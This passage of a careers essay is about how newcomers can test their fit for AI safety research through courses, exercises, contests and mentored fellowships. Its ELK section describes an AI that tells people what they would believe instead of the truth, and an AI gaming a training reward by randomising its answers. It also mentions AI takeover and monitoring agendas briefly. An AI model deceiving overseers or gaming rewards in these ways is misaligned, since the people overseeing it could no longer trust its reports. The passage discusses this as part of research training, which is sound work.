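Exercises are the safest place to start, because someone has checked that each problem has a solution. But this also limits them as a test of fit for research, where a person who gets stuck can't be sure there is an answer.

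ARENA is a course in London that teaches machine-learning skills for AI safety. The five-week course in spring 2025 began with an optional week on neural networks, followed by a week each on interpretability, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and the evaluation of language models, and ended with a week on a project. The project week is the closest to a test of research, since participants no longer have prepared exercises to follow.

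ARENA asks participants how confident they are that technical AI safety is the right career for them. It reports that the average rose from 7.7 to 8.4 out of 10 during the sixth run of the course and from 7.4 to 8.7 during the eighth. These increases are weak evidence that the course tests fit well, because an average can rise when a course reassures nearly everyone, including people who would be happier elsewhere. A course that tests fit well should make some participants less confident, and the averages don't show whether that happened. Enjoyment ratings also do little to distinguish participants when the average is as high as the 9.7 out of 10 that ARENA reports for its 29 in-person participants in early 2026.

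People with jobs can spread the same material over a longer period. *Widening AI Safety's talent pipeline* describes a 2025 course in Sydney and Melbourne that used ARENA's curriculum on 14 full-day Saturdays, with independent study in between. Of the 21 participants, 19 finished. Finishing shows that someone can sustain an interest alongside other commitments, but it is weak evidence that they will be good at research when nearly everyone finishes.

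A replication can be checked against the published result, so the person depends less on an expert judge. If the result doesn't appear, the first thing to check is the beginner's code, although Nanda warns that many papers are misleading or wrong. Tracking down the cause is a good test of patience and care. However, someone who knows the expected result can keep fixing the code until they get it, and so never find out whether they would have caught a false result on their own. Adding a small extension, such as trying the method on a new type of prompt, tests this because there is no published result to match. It takes an extra day or two.

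Weekend sprints, often called hackathons, are useful for people who would otherwise keep reading and never start. Organisers often supply starter code and data, and the deadline forces everyone to produce something. But a team can spend much of the weekend setting up software, and one strong member can end up doing most of the work. A weekend is better for finding out whether someone enjoys the work than for judging how good they are at it.

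All of these tests favour research that is quick and cheap to run. Nanda considers interpretability unusually easy to learn alone because it gives fast feedback and needs little computing power. Other empirical work can be much slower and more expensive. For its early 2027 programme, MATS offers technical fellows up to $16,000 a month for computing. One commenter on *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* agrees that beginners should avoid such costs, but adds that training models across several processors builds skills that industry employers want. Someone who loves getting a new plot every few minutes may find slower work frustrating. If they hope to do it, their second project could be a small training run with at least one overnight experiment.

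## Testing fit for theory and for conceptual work

A week of experiments usually produces some results, even if they are disappointing, but a week of theory can end with half a proof and little sign of whether the other half will take a day or is impossible. Dovetail (2026), a small group working on the mathematics of goal-directed systems, warned applicants to its ten-week fellowship that people seem to need about six weeks to see how the concepts relate to the research problems, and that big results seem to take longer than the whole fellowship.

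Even a finished piece of conceptual work may be hard to judge. Karnofsky (2022), in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, worried that alignment theory has no natural feedback to show whether an insight matters, so people can easily spend years making "fake progress". A quick test of fit therefore has to measure smaller skills that somebody can check within days, rather than whether someone has made a discovery.

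### Theory problems with known answers

In theoretical work, the quickest feedback comes from already solved problems. The simplest exercise is to read a theorem, hide the proof and try to write one. This has to be done without AI systems, because they can prove many such theorems on request.

One small example of a test uses Li and colleagues' guarantee about AI debate, that Bob catches a lie over d rounds with probability at least 1/ρ^d. The task is to work out how many times to repeat the debate so that Bob misses a lie less than 1% of the time. He misses it in one debate with probability at most 1 − 1/ρ^d. If he makes new random choices independently in each debate, he misses it in all N debates with probability at most (1 − 1/ρ^d)^N. Since 1 − x is never more than e^(−x), this is at most e^(−N/ρ^d), which falls below 1% once N exceeds ρ^d × ln(100). For ρ = 4 and d = 3, 295 debates are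 enough.

A full answer gives the formula and explains why the chances of a miss multiply. A common mistake is to add up the chances of success, which suggests that 64 debates are enough, although the chance of missing the lie in all 64 can be as high as 37%. Someone who gets the wrong answer but notices the mistake by trying a simple case, such as two coin tosses, has shown a skill that theorists use daily.

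A mathematics graduate would solve this in minutes, so a real test needs a harder theorem and perhaps a full day. When stuck, the person can uncover the published proof one line at a time. The number of lines uncovered is a rough score to compare with their next attempt. Fields Academy's *Mathematics for AI Safety*, a graduate course for 2026–27, lists readings and lecture notes where they can find suitable theorems.

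Theorists also have to turn vague ideas into definitions. To practise this, someone can take an informal claim from a paper's introduction and try to make it precise before reading the paper's definition. For example, an obvious first way to measure how fragile Alice's case is would be to count how many supporting papers she has to spare. If her claim needs 50 papers out of 99 and she says that 66 support it, she has 16 to spare.

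That definition fails on a second example. Suppose another claim needs only 10 papers and Alice says that 26 support it. She again has 16 more than she needs, and in both cases at least 17 of her papers must be wrong if the claim is false. But if Bob checks one paper at random, he has a 65% chance of finding a wrong one among these 26 and only a 26% chance among the 66 in the first example. A better measure divides the number of papers Alice cites by the smallest number that must be wrong. This gives about 1.5 for the second example and 3.9 for the first, which is close to the 4 that Li and colleagues give for a two-thirds majority. The grader should give more credit for finding the second example than for matching the published definition, because someone working on a new problem has no published definition to match.

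Finding a false step tests whether someone can check an argument. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* sketches a safety argument that would need real understanding of a model. In that argument, catastrophe happens only if A, B and C all happen, each has a probability below 10^−10, and the three are independent, so the probability of catastrophe is below 10^−30. To turn this into an exercise, a friend can delete the independence assumption and mix the flawed argument with several sound ones.

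A good answer points to the multiplication and describes a case where it fails. For example, a single rare fault with probability 5 × 10^−11 might cause A, B and C together. Each premise would still hold, but the probability of catastrophe would be 5 × 10^−11. A very good answer adds that without independence, one can conclude only that the probability is below 10^−10. The sound arguments matter because without them someone could do well by objecting to everything.

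The weakness of all three exercises is that somebody has already chosen a problem with an answer. A person who loves the exercises may hate having no clear problem. MATS's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)* page lists, among its preferences for fellows, being able to do productive research without formal problem statements.

### Open problems in theory

For an open test, the person can take an unsolved question, fix the hours as they would for an empirical project, and have someone judge how far they got. The UK government's AI Security Institute publishes lists of such questions. One list, *Learning Theory*, includes the hypothesis that truthful explanations in a debate are more consistent with one another than deceptive ones. If so, adding rules for debaters to check would rule out false arguments faster than true ones. The task is to formalise this and propose an experiment.

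Suppose someone spends two days on it and assumes that true arguments pass every rule, while each new rule catches a random tenth of the remaining false arguments. After 22 rules, about 10% of the false arguments are left, since 0.9^22 ≈ 0.10. The calculation is correct but proves almost nothing, because it assumes the hypothesis. A dishonest debater could build an argument to pass all the rules at once, and more rules of the same kind wouldn't catch it.

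A judge should give little credit for the formula and a lot for noticing this problem. Someone who then asks which kinds of rules a liar would find hard to satisfy together has improved on their original question, which is a good result for two days. If they instead present the formula as a solution, the judge can point out the assumption and see what they do with another day. Their response to the correction is better evidence of fit than the oversight, since missing one assumption is only weak evidence of poor fit.

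### The contest on eliciting latent knowledge

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center ran a large open test on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means getting an AI to report what it knows even when people can't check. The Center asked entrants to imagine an AI guarding a diamond in a vault. A robber might steal the diamond and tamper with the camera so that everything looks fine. The AI may be able to tell, and the problem is how to train it to answer truthfully when someone asks whether the diamond is safe.

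Rewarding answers that people judge correct doesn't solve the problem, because it could produce either of two kinds of AI. A "direct translator" reports what it knows, while a "human simulator" reports whatever a person watching the camera would believe. Both give the same answers in every case that people understand, so training on those cases rewards them equally. Entrants had to propose a training method that would favour the direct translator.

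The rules in the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* made progress fairly easy to recognise. A proposal earned at least $5,000 if it survived every counterexample already on a published list, even if a new one could break it. The most original and promising ideas could win $50,000. People could also email an outline and, if the staff had time, hear whether it was likely to qualify.

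*ELK prize results* reports that the Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. Most proposals explored approaches the staff had already considered. The Center warned that failing to win was not a consistent sign of a proposal's value, and admitted to fuzzy judgement calls and slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest.

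Karnofsky, who was on the Alignment Research Center's board, wrote that the contest was mostly a way to find researchers to hire. The Center had only two researchers at the time and feared that good candidates were ruling themselves out because they overestimated how much experience they needed. Its *Early 2022 hiring round* accordingly listed having ideas or counterexamples for ELK as a sign of fit, even if the ideas didn't work.

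In the comments on Karnofsky's post, one employee suggested as a rough benchmark that someone with a technical degree but no background in alignment might be a pretty good fit if they came up with a decent proposal in about 30 hours, split evenly between reading, clearing up confusions and looking for an idea. The employee stressed that failing to produce one in that time isn't evidence that someone couldn't do the research. That is probably too generous, because if success is evidence of fit, failure must be at least slight evidence against it. The evidence may be very slight, though, if many good researchers would also fail.

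Karnofsky spent 20 to 30 hours on the contest and produced proposals that would have won $15,000 if board members had been eligible. He had almost no formal technical education, but he had talked about AI safety at length with Paul Christiano, who ran the Center. So his success doesn't show what a newcomer could do in that time.

A manager at the Centre for Effective Altruism, who had never done technical safety research, took a week off to try it. The manager first estimated about a one in three chance of making even a little progress. The manager's proposal handled some of the listed counterexamples but failed on a new one that was very similar. The manager thought that by the end of the third day they had learned most of what there was to learn about life as a junior researcher, and was less sure that the last day or two were worthwhile.

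By the definitions used here, the contest tested conceptual work more than theory, since most entries were prose arguments that nobody could prove right. But requiring a specific counterexample gave entrants much faster feedback than they would have got on an ordinary essay.

The published results are still a useful exercise for someone who hasn't read them. They group proposals into families and explain how each one fails, so a person can cover the explanation, read the proposal and look for the flaw. One proposal starts from two situations with identical camera footage, where the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. The human simulator must answer the same way in both, while the direct translator answers differently, so the proposal is to reward AIs whose answers vary more.

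The flaw is that an AI can vary its answers without telling the truth. It can use its internal state as a source of random numbers and describe any situation that fits the footage. A person who writes only "the AI might cheat" deserves no credit, because that doesn't explain how cheating would earn the reward. A different method of cheating deserves full credit if it works, though the person may need someone else to check that.

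We can't tell from the entrants how well the contest predicts later success, because that would require following the losers as well as the winners. Jacob Hilton was one of eight prizewinners among the 25 entrants in the Alignment Research Center's first round of judging, and he is now the center's vice-president of research. But he also has a doctorate in set theory and worked at OpenAI, so his career doesn't show that the contest is useful for identifying talent that a CV would miss.

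The Center's own tests have changed a lot since then. The Alignment Research Center's *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers* (2023) describes a three-hour test of mathematics and computer science puzzles, followed by a phone call and a day of on-site interviews. The Center now sets significantly higher requirements for anyone it hires without a visiting stint first, which suggests that it doesn't fully trust a short test to determine fit.

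The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* describes a 2026 contest to improve on Wu and colleagues' method for random neural networks. The contest ranks entries by their error within a computing limit. The announcement describes the Center's earlier prize problems as either more educational or less central to its research. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) announced networks four times as deep as those in the warm-up and a total prize pool of over $150,000.

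A leaderboard is fairer than a fuzzy judgement, but a high score can come from clever tuning as well as from understanding. The organisers therefore added two prizes, of $10,000 and $20,000, for the ideas that taught them most. In its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026), the Alignment Research Center told entrants to label unchecked explanations as guesswork. Anyone writing up a test project can do the same, so that a judge can distinguish what the person understands from what they hope is true.

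### Current programmes and their entry tasks

Dovetail's 2026 application was a useful short test for people considering theory. After a 20-minute conversation and an hour-long interview about possible projects, applicants spent 6 to 10 hours writing a research proposal, for which Dovetail paid £200. It expected them to be ready for graduate-level mathematics but not to know the field already. The round has closed, but its page includes one-page descriptions of sample problems. Someone could still spend the same number of hours writing a proposal for one of them and ask a mathematician to comment.

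Other applications are much less informative. Iliad runs programmes in applied mathematics for alignment, and Iliad (2026) says that applying to its 11- to 14-week fellowships takes about ten minutes. A rejection based on so short an application should hardly change anyone's view of their fit. Iliad describes its month-long course as 20 day-long modules with about six and a half hours of learning a day, which makes it a better test. Iliad's launch post, *Announcing*, describes excellent performance on the course as a possible route into the fellowship.

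The Alignment Project is a much larger source of funding for theory, but it isn't an entry test for individuals. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* limited the fund to researchers at universities, non-profits or companies. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round drew more than 800 applications, of which 101 were shortlisted and 60 funded. Reviewers considered the strength of the team along with the project's relevance, feasibility and other qualities, so a rejected applicant can't tell how much of the decision was about them.

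UK AISI had expected another round in summer 2026, but its page *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme that year is unlikely. Dovetail's funding came from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, one of the Alignment Project's backers, rather than from the Project itself. The Project's free lists of open problems are probably its most useful product for a newcomer.

### Written tests for conceptual work

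A person has to understand an argument before criticising it, and its author is the best judge of whether they do. The test is to write a summary that the author would accept as fair. *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) is a good essay to summarise because it contains several probabilities that are easy to confuse. The person could explain in 150 words why Christiano thinks people should work at ARC now.

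A fair summary would include these steps. Christiano thinks there is a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. If they do, most current research would fail together, so the world needs a backup. The Center hopes to explain how neural networks produce their behaviour and use those explanations to train safer ones. He thinks such explanations very likely exist, but gives less than even odds that finding them is practical. He gives the Center about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time, but thinks the work is still worth doing because success would greatly reduce the risk.

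One commenter took Christiano to mean that current AI models would stay aligned or under control in the other 70–80% of cases. Christiano replied that he meant something narrower, that a method "breaks down" when nobody can use it to get competitive work from an AI without the AI taking over. Even if the methods could work, developers might apply them too poorly to prevent a takeover. A summary that turned the 20–30% into a 70–80% chance of safety would therefore fail, even with every number copied correctly.

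The commenter replied that this cleared up most of the confusion. Exchanges like this also let a person run the test without taking up an author's time. They can choose an essay whose author has corrected misreadings in the comments, write a summary before reading the comments, and then check the summary for the same misreadings. An author who rejects a summary may have written unclearly, so it helps to see whether other careful readers made the same mistake.

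The next test is to write a critique and see how the author responds. Christiano, for example, hopes that explanations are practical to find, and he draws on the history of mathematics, in which people have reliably explained the surprising patterns they discovered. A critic might object that mathematicians tend to study patterns they have some hope of explaining, whereas training selects whatever makes a network perform well. Success in explaining mathematical patterns would then be a poor guide to whether people can explain what training produces.

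This critique gives a reason why a necessary step in the argument might fail. A grader should also check that it doesn't claim too much. It doesn't dispute Christiano's belief that explanations exist, and he already thinks the chance that they are practical to find is below 50%. To matter, the critique has to show that the chance is well below his estimate, perhaps with examples of patterns that people found easily but took very long to explain. Without such examples, it is a reasonable question but not yet a strong objection.

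The author's response is a second, noisy measure of a critique's quality. Silence means little, because authors are busy and tend to answer people they know. A reply that corrects a misreading counts against the critique, while a new argument in defence suggests that the original one had a gap. The best result is a revision. When Karnofsky read a draft of the ELK report, he asked why some very basic steps wouldn't solve the problem. The authors had assumed that readers would see why, so they added an explanation, though the conclusion stayed the same. As a board member, he could get an answer more easily than a stranger could.

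Ranking research agendas tests a person's judgement about what is worth doing, which is part of research taste. The person might rank agendas by how much ten new researchers would reduce the risk from AI over the next three years. The options could include Christiano's programme, monitoring AI systems so that they can't do serious damage, and the work of Sequent, an organisation described in *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026). Sequent looks for principled reasons to expect that alignment seen in testing will carry over to situations people can't easily control.

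The person ranks three options, writes a paragraph of reasons for each choice, and predicts how three researchers with different views will rank the same options. Then they ask the researchers. The order itself is a poor measure, because a random guess has a one in six chance of matching a given researcher's order. The reasons are more useful, since the person can count how many important considerations they missed and how many of their own the researchers thought worth answering.

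A person who ranks Christiano's programme last because it will probably fail shouldn't get much credit for that reason, since Christiano agrees that it will probably fail. A better reason would be that monitoring could protect people even if nobody learns to explain neural networks, or that the Center's mathematics might succeed and still have little to do with safety. Christiano would dispute both, so these are real disagreements. A person who gives one of these reasons and also predicts his answer to it has done well, whichever agenda they rank first.

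### Can anyone judge this work early?

In the forum essay *Is theory good or bad for AI safety?*, a researcher at PIBBSS describes seeing funders pay for "word salad" because they lacked the background to notice that it was empty. The researcher has also seen people dismiss mild and obviously useful ideas as too theoretical because they didn't understand them. A beginner's work could be misjudged in either way, and it would be hard for the beginner to know which.

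Early success can also mislead. The same essay describes "elegance traps", in which researchers keep extending a promising early result long after it has stopped producing useful ideas. A short test would show only the promising start. A lack of early success can mislead too, since other scientists took a long time to understand or apply the ideas of Cantor and Dirac. The author suspects that such people could have succeeded sooner by testing and explaining their ideas better, and a beginner can at least practise both.

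But some of the necessary skills are visible within days. It's clear whether a person has found the gap in a proof, and an author can say whether a summary of their work is fair. After two interviews and a short proposal, Dovetail expects to have a pretty good sense of whether it would work well with someone. Judges of conceptual work can probably agree on some kinds of quality too, as Carlsmith thinks philosophers often do.

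Both sides are probably right about different things. A week of theoretical work can show whether someone knows enough mathematics and enjoys using it, but not whether they will choose theorems that matter. A week of conceptual work can show whether someone reads carefully, notices gaps and responds well to criticism. Those skills are necessary but may not be enough, since many careful critics never have a valuable idea of their own. A poor result is clearer evidence than a good one, provided the person had enough background for the test to be fair.

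### When the judge shares one's outlook

Praise from someone who already agrees with the conclusion is hard to interpret, because they may like the argument for its quality or for supporting what they believe. Asking more people from the same circle doesn't help much. If each judge's grades correlate 0.33 with later performance, the earlier formula for averaging tests gives a combined validity of only 0.35 for two like-minded judges whose grades correlate 0.8 with each other, compared with 0.41 for two judges from different schools of thought whose grades correlate 0.3.

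This assumes that the judges are equally good, so it isn't a reason to pick an opponent who knows nothing about the subject. One way to choose is to ask potential judges for an example of excellent work whose conclusion they reject. Someone who can name one and explain its merits can probably judge the quality of work they disagree with.

A stronger check is to write on both sides of a question. For example, someone could write one page arguing that Christiano's explanations are practical to find and another arguing that they aren't, then send both to a supporter and a critic of his programme without saying which page they believe. Suppose the supporter gives the favourable page 8 out of 10 and the unfavourable page 5, while the critic gives the favourable page 4 and the unfavourable page 7. Each page averages 6, so the difference in each judge's scores seems to come from outlook. If the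 person had sent only the favourable page to the supporter, their one score would have been an 8, two points above that page's average.

It also helps to ask judges for faults instead of a grade. A judge who likes the conclusion can still name the weakest step in the argument, and one who dislikes it can name the step they would have to reject. If both name the same step, it is probably weak. If the judge who dislikes the conclusion can only call the whole approach misguided, the person has learned about a disagreement in the field but very little about their own fit.

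## Trial collaborations with mentors and partners

A *trial collaboration* is a time-limited project with a mentor or partner, after which either side can stop. A mentor who meets the researcher every week, or a partner on the same project, can see how much prodding the work took, which someone reading the finished write-up can't. In *Notes from seeking advice for entering (technical) AI safety (research)*, Madeleine L (2026) summarizes the advice of people at an Oxford conference as doing things, ideally with others, because newcomers need to update their views as fast as possible.

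### What a collaborator can see

A person can judge how they respond to criticism by tracking whether the mentor has to repeat a point. If a mentor says in week two that an experiment needs a comparison with the simplest possible method, adding that comparison shows only that the person can follow an instruction. Including one in a new experiment in week six before anyone asks shows that they have learned from the criticism. Mentors who think about a project for an hour a week will sometimes be wrong about it, so obeying every suggestion isn't a good sign. It's better to explain a disagreement and then run a quick experiment to settle it.

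Working with a mentor also shows whether someone is stuck or just slow, which is hard to tell from a solo project. Someone who lost four days alone to a problem that a mentor solves in ten minutes was stuck, and may do far better in a team than their solo project suggested. Getting little done between meetings despite knowing exactly what to do next points to slowness instead. The log from an earlier solo project gives a baseline for comparison.

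Finally, the person can compare their judgement with the mentor's. Before each experiment, both can write down what they expect to happen, and the result shows who was closer. This is a fairer test than guessing the mentor's advice, because the mentor can also be wrong. But they may seriously disagree only five times in 12 weeks. Even if their judgement were equally good, the mentor would have a 19% chance of being right in at least four of those cases. The person will probably learn more from the mentor's reasons than from the score.

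Mentors may be too polite to volunteer bad news, and a general question such as "how did I do?" tends to get a general answer. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an analysis of the fellowship's own data, found that mentors' ratings of separate qualities mostly reflect one overall impression. Better questions are "what would you have done differently in week three?" and "would you take me on for a different project?"

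### From an afternoon to two years

The quickest way to try a collaboration is to help with somebody else's project for a few hours, which is long enough to find out whether two people understand each other. A MATS fellow supervised by Nanda once offered on Manifund (a site where people raise money for charitable projects) to give newcomers a precise specification for an experiment, which they would spend an afternoon coding. AI tools could now write most of that code, so a newcomer would learn more by checking the results and discussing them with the researcher.

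In *Research program for AI risks*, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) describes its remote programme, which pairs newcomers with mentors for three months. Mentees choose to work 5 to 20 hours a week, or roughly 65 to 260 hours in total, and finish with a Demo Day that AI safety organisations attend. Mentors put in 2 to 10 hours a week. On an older version of its site, SPAR told mentees to assume they would not be paid.

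AI Safety Camp also runs online for three months, but in teams. According to an organiser of the 2025 camp, team members must commit to at least 10 hours a week. Project leads need an idea and some research experience, so they may be only a little more experienced than their team members. This can make the camp a good test of working with peers, but a weaker way to compare your judgement with an expert's. In its 2024 announcement, the camp advised teams not to commit beyond the official end, but to continue afterwards if they worked well together.

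A part-time project at five hours a week takes less total time than two weeks of full-time work. Someone can do it while keeping their job, and it lasts long enough for a mentor to see whether they learn from criticism. However, it can't show whether they would enjoy doing research all day, because someone who looks forward to five hours of experiments after a week of office work may not enjoy forty hours of them.

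Full-time fellowships let people test their fit through mentored research. Pivotal's fellowship offers 9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London, with a stipend of £6,000–8,000, £2,000 towards accommodation, travel support and at least £2,500 for computing. Most fellows produce a paper or report of 10 to 20 pages. The next MATS programme runs for 12 weeks, from 19 January to 10 April 2027, and pays $6,400 a month plus housing, meals and travel. Its applications have closed, but the previous summer round opened in mid-December, so people who want a place next summer could watch for an announcement around then.

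Other fellowships suit more specific doubts. LASR Labs has small teams take a project from idea to publication, which would suit someone unsure about working closely with peers. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists it at £15,000 for 13 weeks. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Research Fellowship 2026* placed fellows in its team for eight weeks to work on their own projects about reducing suffering in the long-term future. A place like that gives someone considering conceptual work daily contact with people who do it professionally.

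| Form | Length | Hours a week | Pay | When to stop or continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help on someone's project | An afternoon or more | A few | Usually none | After any task |
| SPAR or AI Safety Camp | 3 months | 5–20 | SPAR: assume none | Final presentation |
| Pivotal | 9 weeks | Full-time | £6,000–8,000 | Before the extension |
| MATS | 12 weeks | Full-time | $19,200, housing and meals | Before the extension |
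| Fellowship extension | Pivotal: up to 6 months; MATS: 6–12 months | Full-time | Funded | End of the extension |
| MATS Residency | 6–24 months | Full-time | $155,000–285,000 a year | End of the contract |

Fellows can apply what they learn from a first piece of work when deciding whether to extend, before making most of the commitment. During the 12 weeks, MATS fellows typically write a research plan and present a poster. Extensions then depend on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of that work. About 75% of MATS fellows and 70% of Pivotal fellows continue, so continuing is only mildly encouraging. If MATS kept the top three-quarters, and its judgement correlated 0.5 with fit, those who stayed would average about 0.2 standard deviations above the whole group in fit. Leaving is also weak evidence about fit, since some fellows presumably had a job or a degree to go to.

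An extension also tests how well fellows work on their own, because MATS expects them to be much more independent by then. Someone who did well when a mentor got them unstuck every week may find out in the fifth month that they can't plan a project alone. Others may find that they prefer having less supervision.

The MATS Residency, which takes up to 30 people a year, is too large a commitment to be a trial for a beginner. Applicants need a substantial body of work, though it can come from another field. One of its three tracks, Bridge, is for people such as machine-learning professors and policy researchers who want to redirect their research towards AI safety. They already know they can do research, and are testing whether their skills carry over. Larkin also lists a residency at Anthropic for established technical leaders that can be as short as six weeks. Anyone who can get a place there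 should probably try it before signing up for two years elsewhere.

### Person, mentor and project

The result of a trial depends on the mentor and the project as well as on how good the person is at the work. The mentor may be attentive, absent or a poor match. The project's question may have an answer that anyone competent would have found in three months, or no answer at all. MATS fellows also get help from research managers, who check in regularly and help with stalled projects, so someone who does well with that support might struggle in a job without it.

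The mentor often supplies the project too. In the stream that MATS's *OpenAI Safety Team* page describes, most fellows work with one or two mentors on something that fits into the mentors' ongoing research. This is a sensible way to get useful work done quickly, but succeeding at it is little evidence of the fellow's taste in research questions. Mentors could also judge the same person differently. In the MATS selection data, interpretability streams gave a lot of weight to applicants' mathematics and research skills, while streams on controlling and overseeing AI valued software engineering and soft skills.

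Results also depend on the kind of work. *Report and retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* explains that an earlier round of Dovetail's theory fellowship had led to no papers because it hadn't yet produced results, and that comparable projects that do lead to papers mostly have an empirical core. Someone who wrote a paper in an empirical fellowship and nothing in a theory one therefore isn't necessarily better at experiments. Comparing themselves with other people in the theory fellowship would be a better test.

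The earlier formula for averaging tests shows how much this confusion matters. Suppose, for illustration, that fit, the mentor, the project, and everything else (such as illness or a noisy flat) each explain a quarter of the variation in trial results. The result of a single trial then has a correlation of 0.5 with fit. The table gives the position of someone who scores one standard deviation below average in every trial.

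| Trials, all disappointing | Best estimate of fit | Chance of being better than the typical person |
|---|---|---|
| One trial | −0.50 | 28% |
| Two, same mentor and project | −0.57 | 25% |
| Two, same mentor, new project | −0.67 | 21% |
| Two, new mentor and new project | −0.80 | 15% |

After one bad trial, a person still has more than a one-in-four chance of being a good fit. A second bad trial with the same mentor and project barely changes that chance, but one with a different mentor and project nearly halves it. Good results work the same way, so two successes with different mentors would give an 85% chance of being a better fit than the typical person. If one trial goes badly and the other equally well, the estimate of the person's fit returns to zero, the level of a typical person, and they have mostly learned that mentors or projects matter a lot to them.

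This is a reason to be careful about treating an extension with the same mentor as confirmation of fit. An extension may be the best way to finish a paper, but a trial elsewhere gives better evidence of fit for the direction as a whole. The exception is someone who expects to keep working with that mentor. They need to know how well the two of them get on, so they have no reason to average that out across mentors.

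To separate these causes, the person should change the mentor and keep the direction in the second trial. Someone might do badly in interpretability with a mentor who replies once a fortnight, then do well in theory with one who talks to them every day. This could mean that theory suits them better, or just that they need daily conversation. A second interpretability project with the attentive mentor would have been a better test. If it also went badly, and both mentors independently complained that the experiments didn't address the question, the person would have good reason to think the weakness was their own. If it went well, they would know to look for an attentive supervisor.

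A new mentor usually brings a new project, so a person comparing two trials can't tell whether the mentor or the project made the difference. Talking to the mentor's other fellows can help. If three out of four stalled on different projects, the mentor is more likely to be the cause than if only one did. This takes only a few conversations, although fellows who know that the mentor may write their next reference won't always be frank.

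Another three months is a long time to spend getting a second mentor's opinion. SPAR has no official limit on how many projects a mentee can join, and its older site says that organisers step in only when someone's total exceeds 30 hours a week. A mentee could therefore get two mentors' views in one season by doing two projects at eight hours a week each, though neither might get enough attention. AI Safety Camp officially allows people to join only one team, because those who joined more usually ran out of time and dropped one. They can still help other teams informally, which lets them see how a different project lead works without much commitment.

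A trial can help a person find a research direction that suits them better. PIBBSS, a fellowship for researchers from other fields, describes a 2024 fellow who went into developmental interpretability, which studies how structure forms inside a model during training. The programme thought this suited his interests and expertise, and that he might not have made the move otherwise. If he had judged his fit for alignment research by how well some other agenda suited him, he could have drawn the wrong conclusion.

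### Which trials are on offer

People can only try the projects that mentors propose. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026), Garg sorted the projects and mentor streams of MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp by research theme to see where the field is betting on training its next researchers. Garg treats each project as a bet by a senior researcher, which is a useful correction for anyone who reads the lists as a neutral range of options. A theme may have many places because senior researchers think it is promising or because it splits easily into three-month projects, but neither reason makes it the right direction for a given applicant.

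For spring 2026, SPAR offered more than 130 projects, which it called the largest round of any AI safety research fellowship. About 58 were on alignment, evaluations and control (limiting the damage that a misaligned AI could do), about 45 on policy and governance, and about 21 on security. A project's theme doesn't determine whether the work involves experiments, proofs or arguments, so an applicant has to read the project descriptions to find out what the daily work would be.

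The projects on AI Safety Camp's 2026 list vary widely. One team planned to investigate when probes, simple classifiers that monitor a model's internal workings, fail on new data, which is clearly a trial of empirical work. Another set out to find the smallest set of assumptions under which AI would cause human extinction, and expected to publish its findings as an essay, which is clearly a trial of conceptual work. A third wanted to turn conceptual arguments about future kinds of AI into formal ones and then plan how to test them, so a member could try several kinds of work. The list also included making short videos and organising protests, which don't test fit for research.

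One of the seven MATS tracks is theory, and specialised programmes such as Dovetail and Iliad offer more mathematics. But someone who applies widely and takes the first offer will tend to test their fit for whichever direction has the most places. After a good empirical project, they may settle on empirical work without having tried theory, even though the project should not have changed their estimate of their fit for theory.

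The usual advice on getting into these programs makes them worse tests of fit. SPAR's *Advice for applying* tells people to choose projects that match their existing skills, because mentors often want specific expertise and may turn down brilliant applicants who lack it. It also suggests avoiding popular projects, since the most popular one in autumn 2025 drew 249 applications. Both suggestions help applicants win a place, but the first steers software engineers to projects that need software engineers, where they will mostly confirm what they already know. A reasonable compromise is a project that needs one of the applicant's current skills but lets them spend most of their hours on something new. For example, a mathematician who has never run an experiment could join an interpretability team that needs help with linear algebra.

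### What alumni careers can show

MATS says that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. In January 2026 it put the share at about 80% for all alumni. MATS counted different groups and described the field in slightly different words, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that people are leaving. Both figures show most alumni working in the field, which is reassuring for anyone worried about finding a job there.

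It is much harder to tell how many fellows entered AI safety because of MATS. The programme chooses people who are already able and keen to work in the field, and many would have entered it anyway. If 60 of every 100 fellows would have done so, MATS added 15 more, and if 75 would have, it added none, but the published figure would be 75% in both cases. To tell these cases apart, someone would have to compare fellows with very similar applicants who narrowly missed a place.

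Even that comparison would measure the effect on careers, and a fellowship can help a career without revealing or creating fit. It provides a reference from a well-known researcher, a circle of future colleagues and a name that employers recognise, all of which would help a mediocre researcher get hired. The figure also counts people who changed direction within the field, so a fellow who found theory unbearable and moved into policy may count as a success. That discovery could well be the trial's most useful result, but the percentage doesn't distinguish this fellow from one who carried on as planned.

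Data from outside MATS have similar problems. *Where do AI safety fellows go* analyses 647 profiles from nine fellowships and estimates that around 80% of alumni still work in AI safety. Its author calls this a rough result, based partly on quick personal judgements about who counted. The profiles cover only alumni who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, perhaps a third to a half of the total, and those who left the field have less reason to mention it. One commenter noted that the data covered 218 MATS alumni, while MATS claimed 446. If 80% of those 218 were in the field, the true share for all 446 could be anywhere from 39% to 90%, depending on how many of the others were too. MATS's own alumni survey is also voluntary, and according to the analysis of its selection data, successful alumni are more likely to answer.

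The same profiles give some idea of how often people try more than one programme. About 21.5% had done at least one other fellowship; 12.4% had done one beforehand, 11.1% afterwards, and some did both. The author thinks repeat fellowships look inefficient, while one commenter compares them to students interning at several companies before graduating. Another commenter wondered how many people return for the funding and would be better off with a grant. For testing fit, the internship comparison seems right, as long as the second programme brings a new mentor and the person isn't there mainly for the money.

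Only 13 of the recorded links were between MATS and SPAR, in either direction, and nine were between MATS and AI Safety Camp. The author expects profiles to leave out the less competitive programmes, so the real numbers are probably higher. Still, many people seem to enter a full-time fellowship without first spending a few hours a week on a mentored project, even though they would lose far less that way if they disliked the work.

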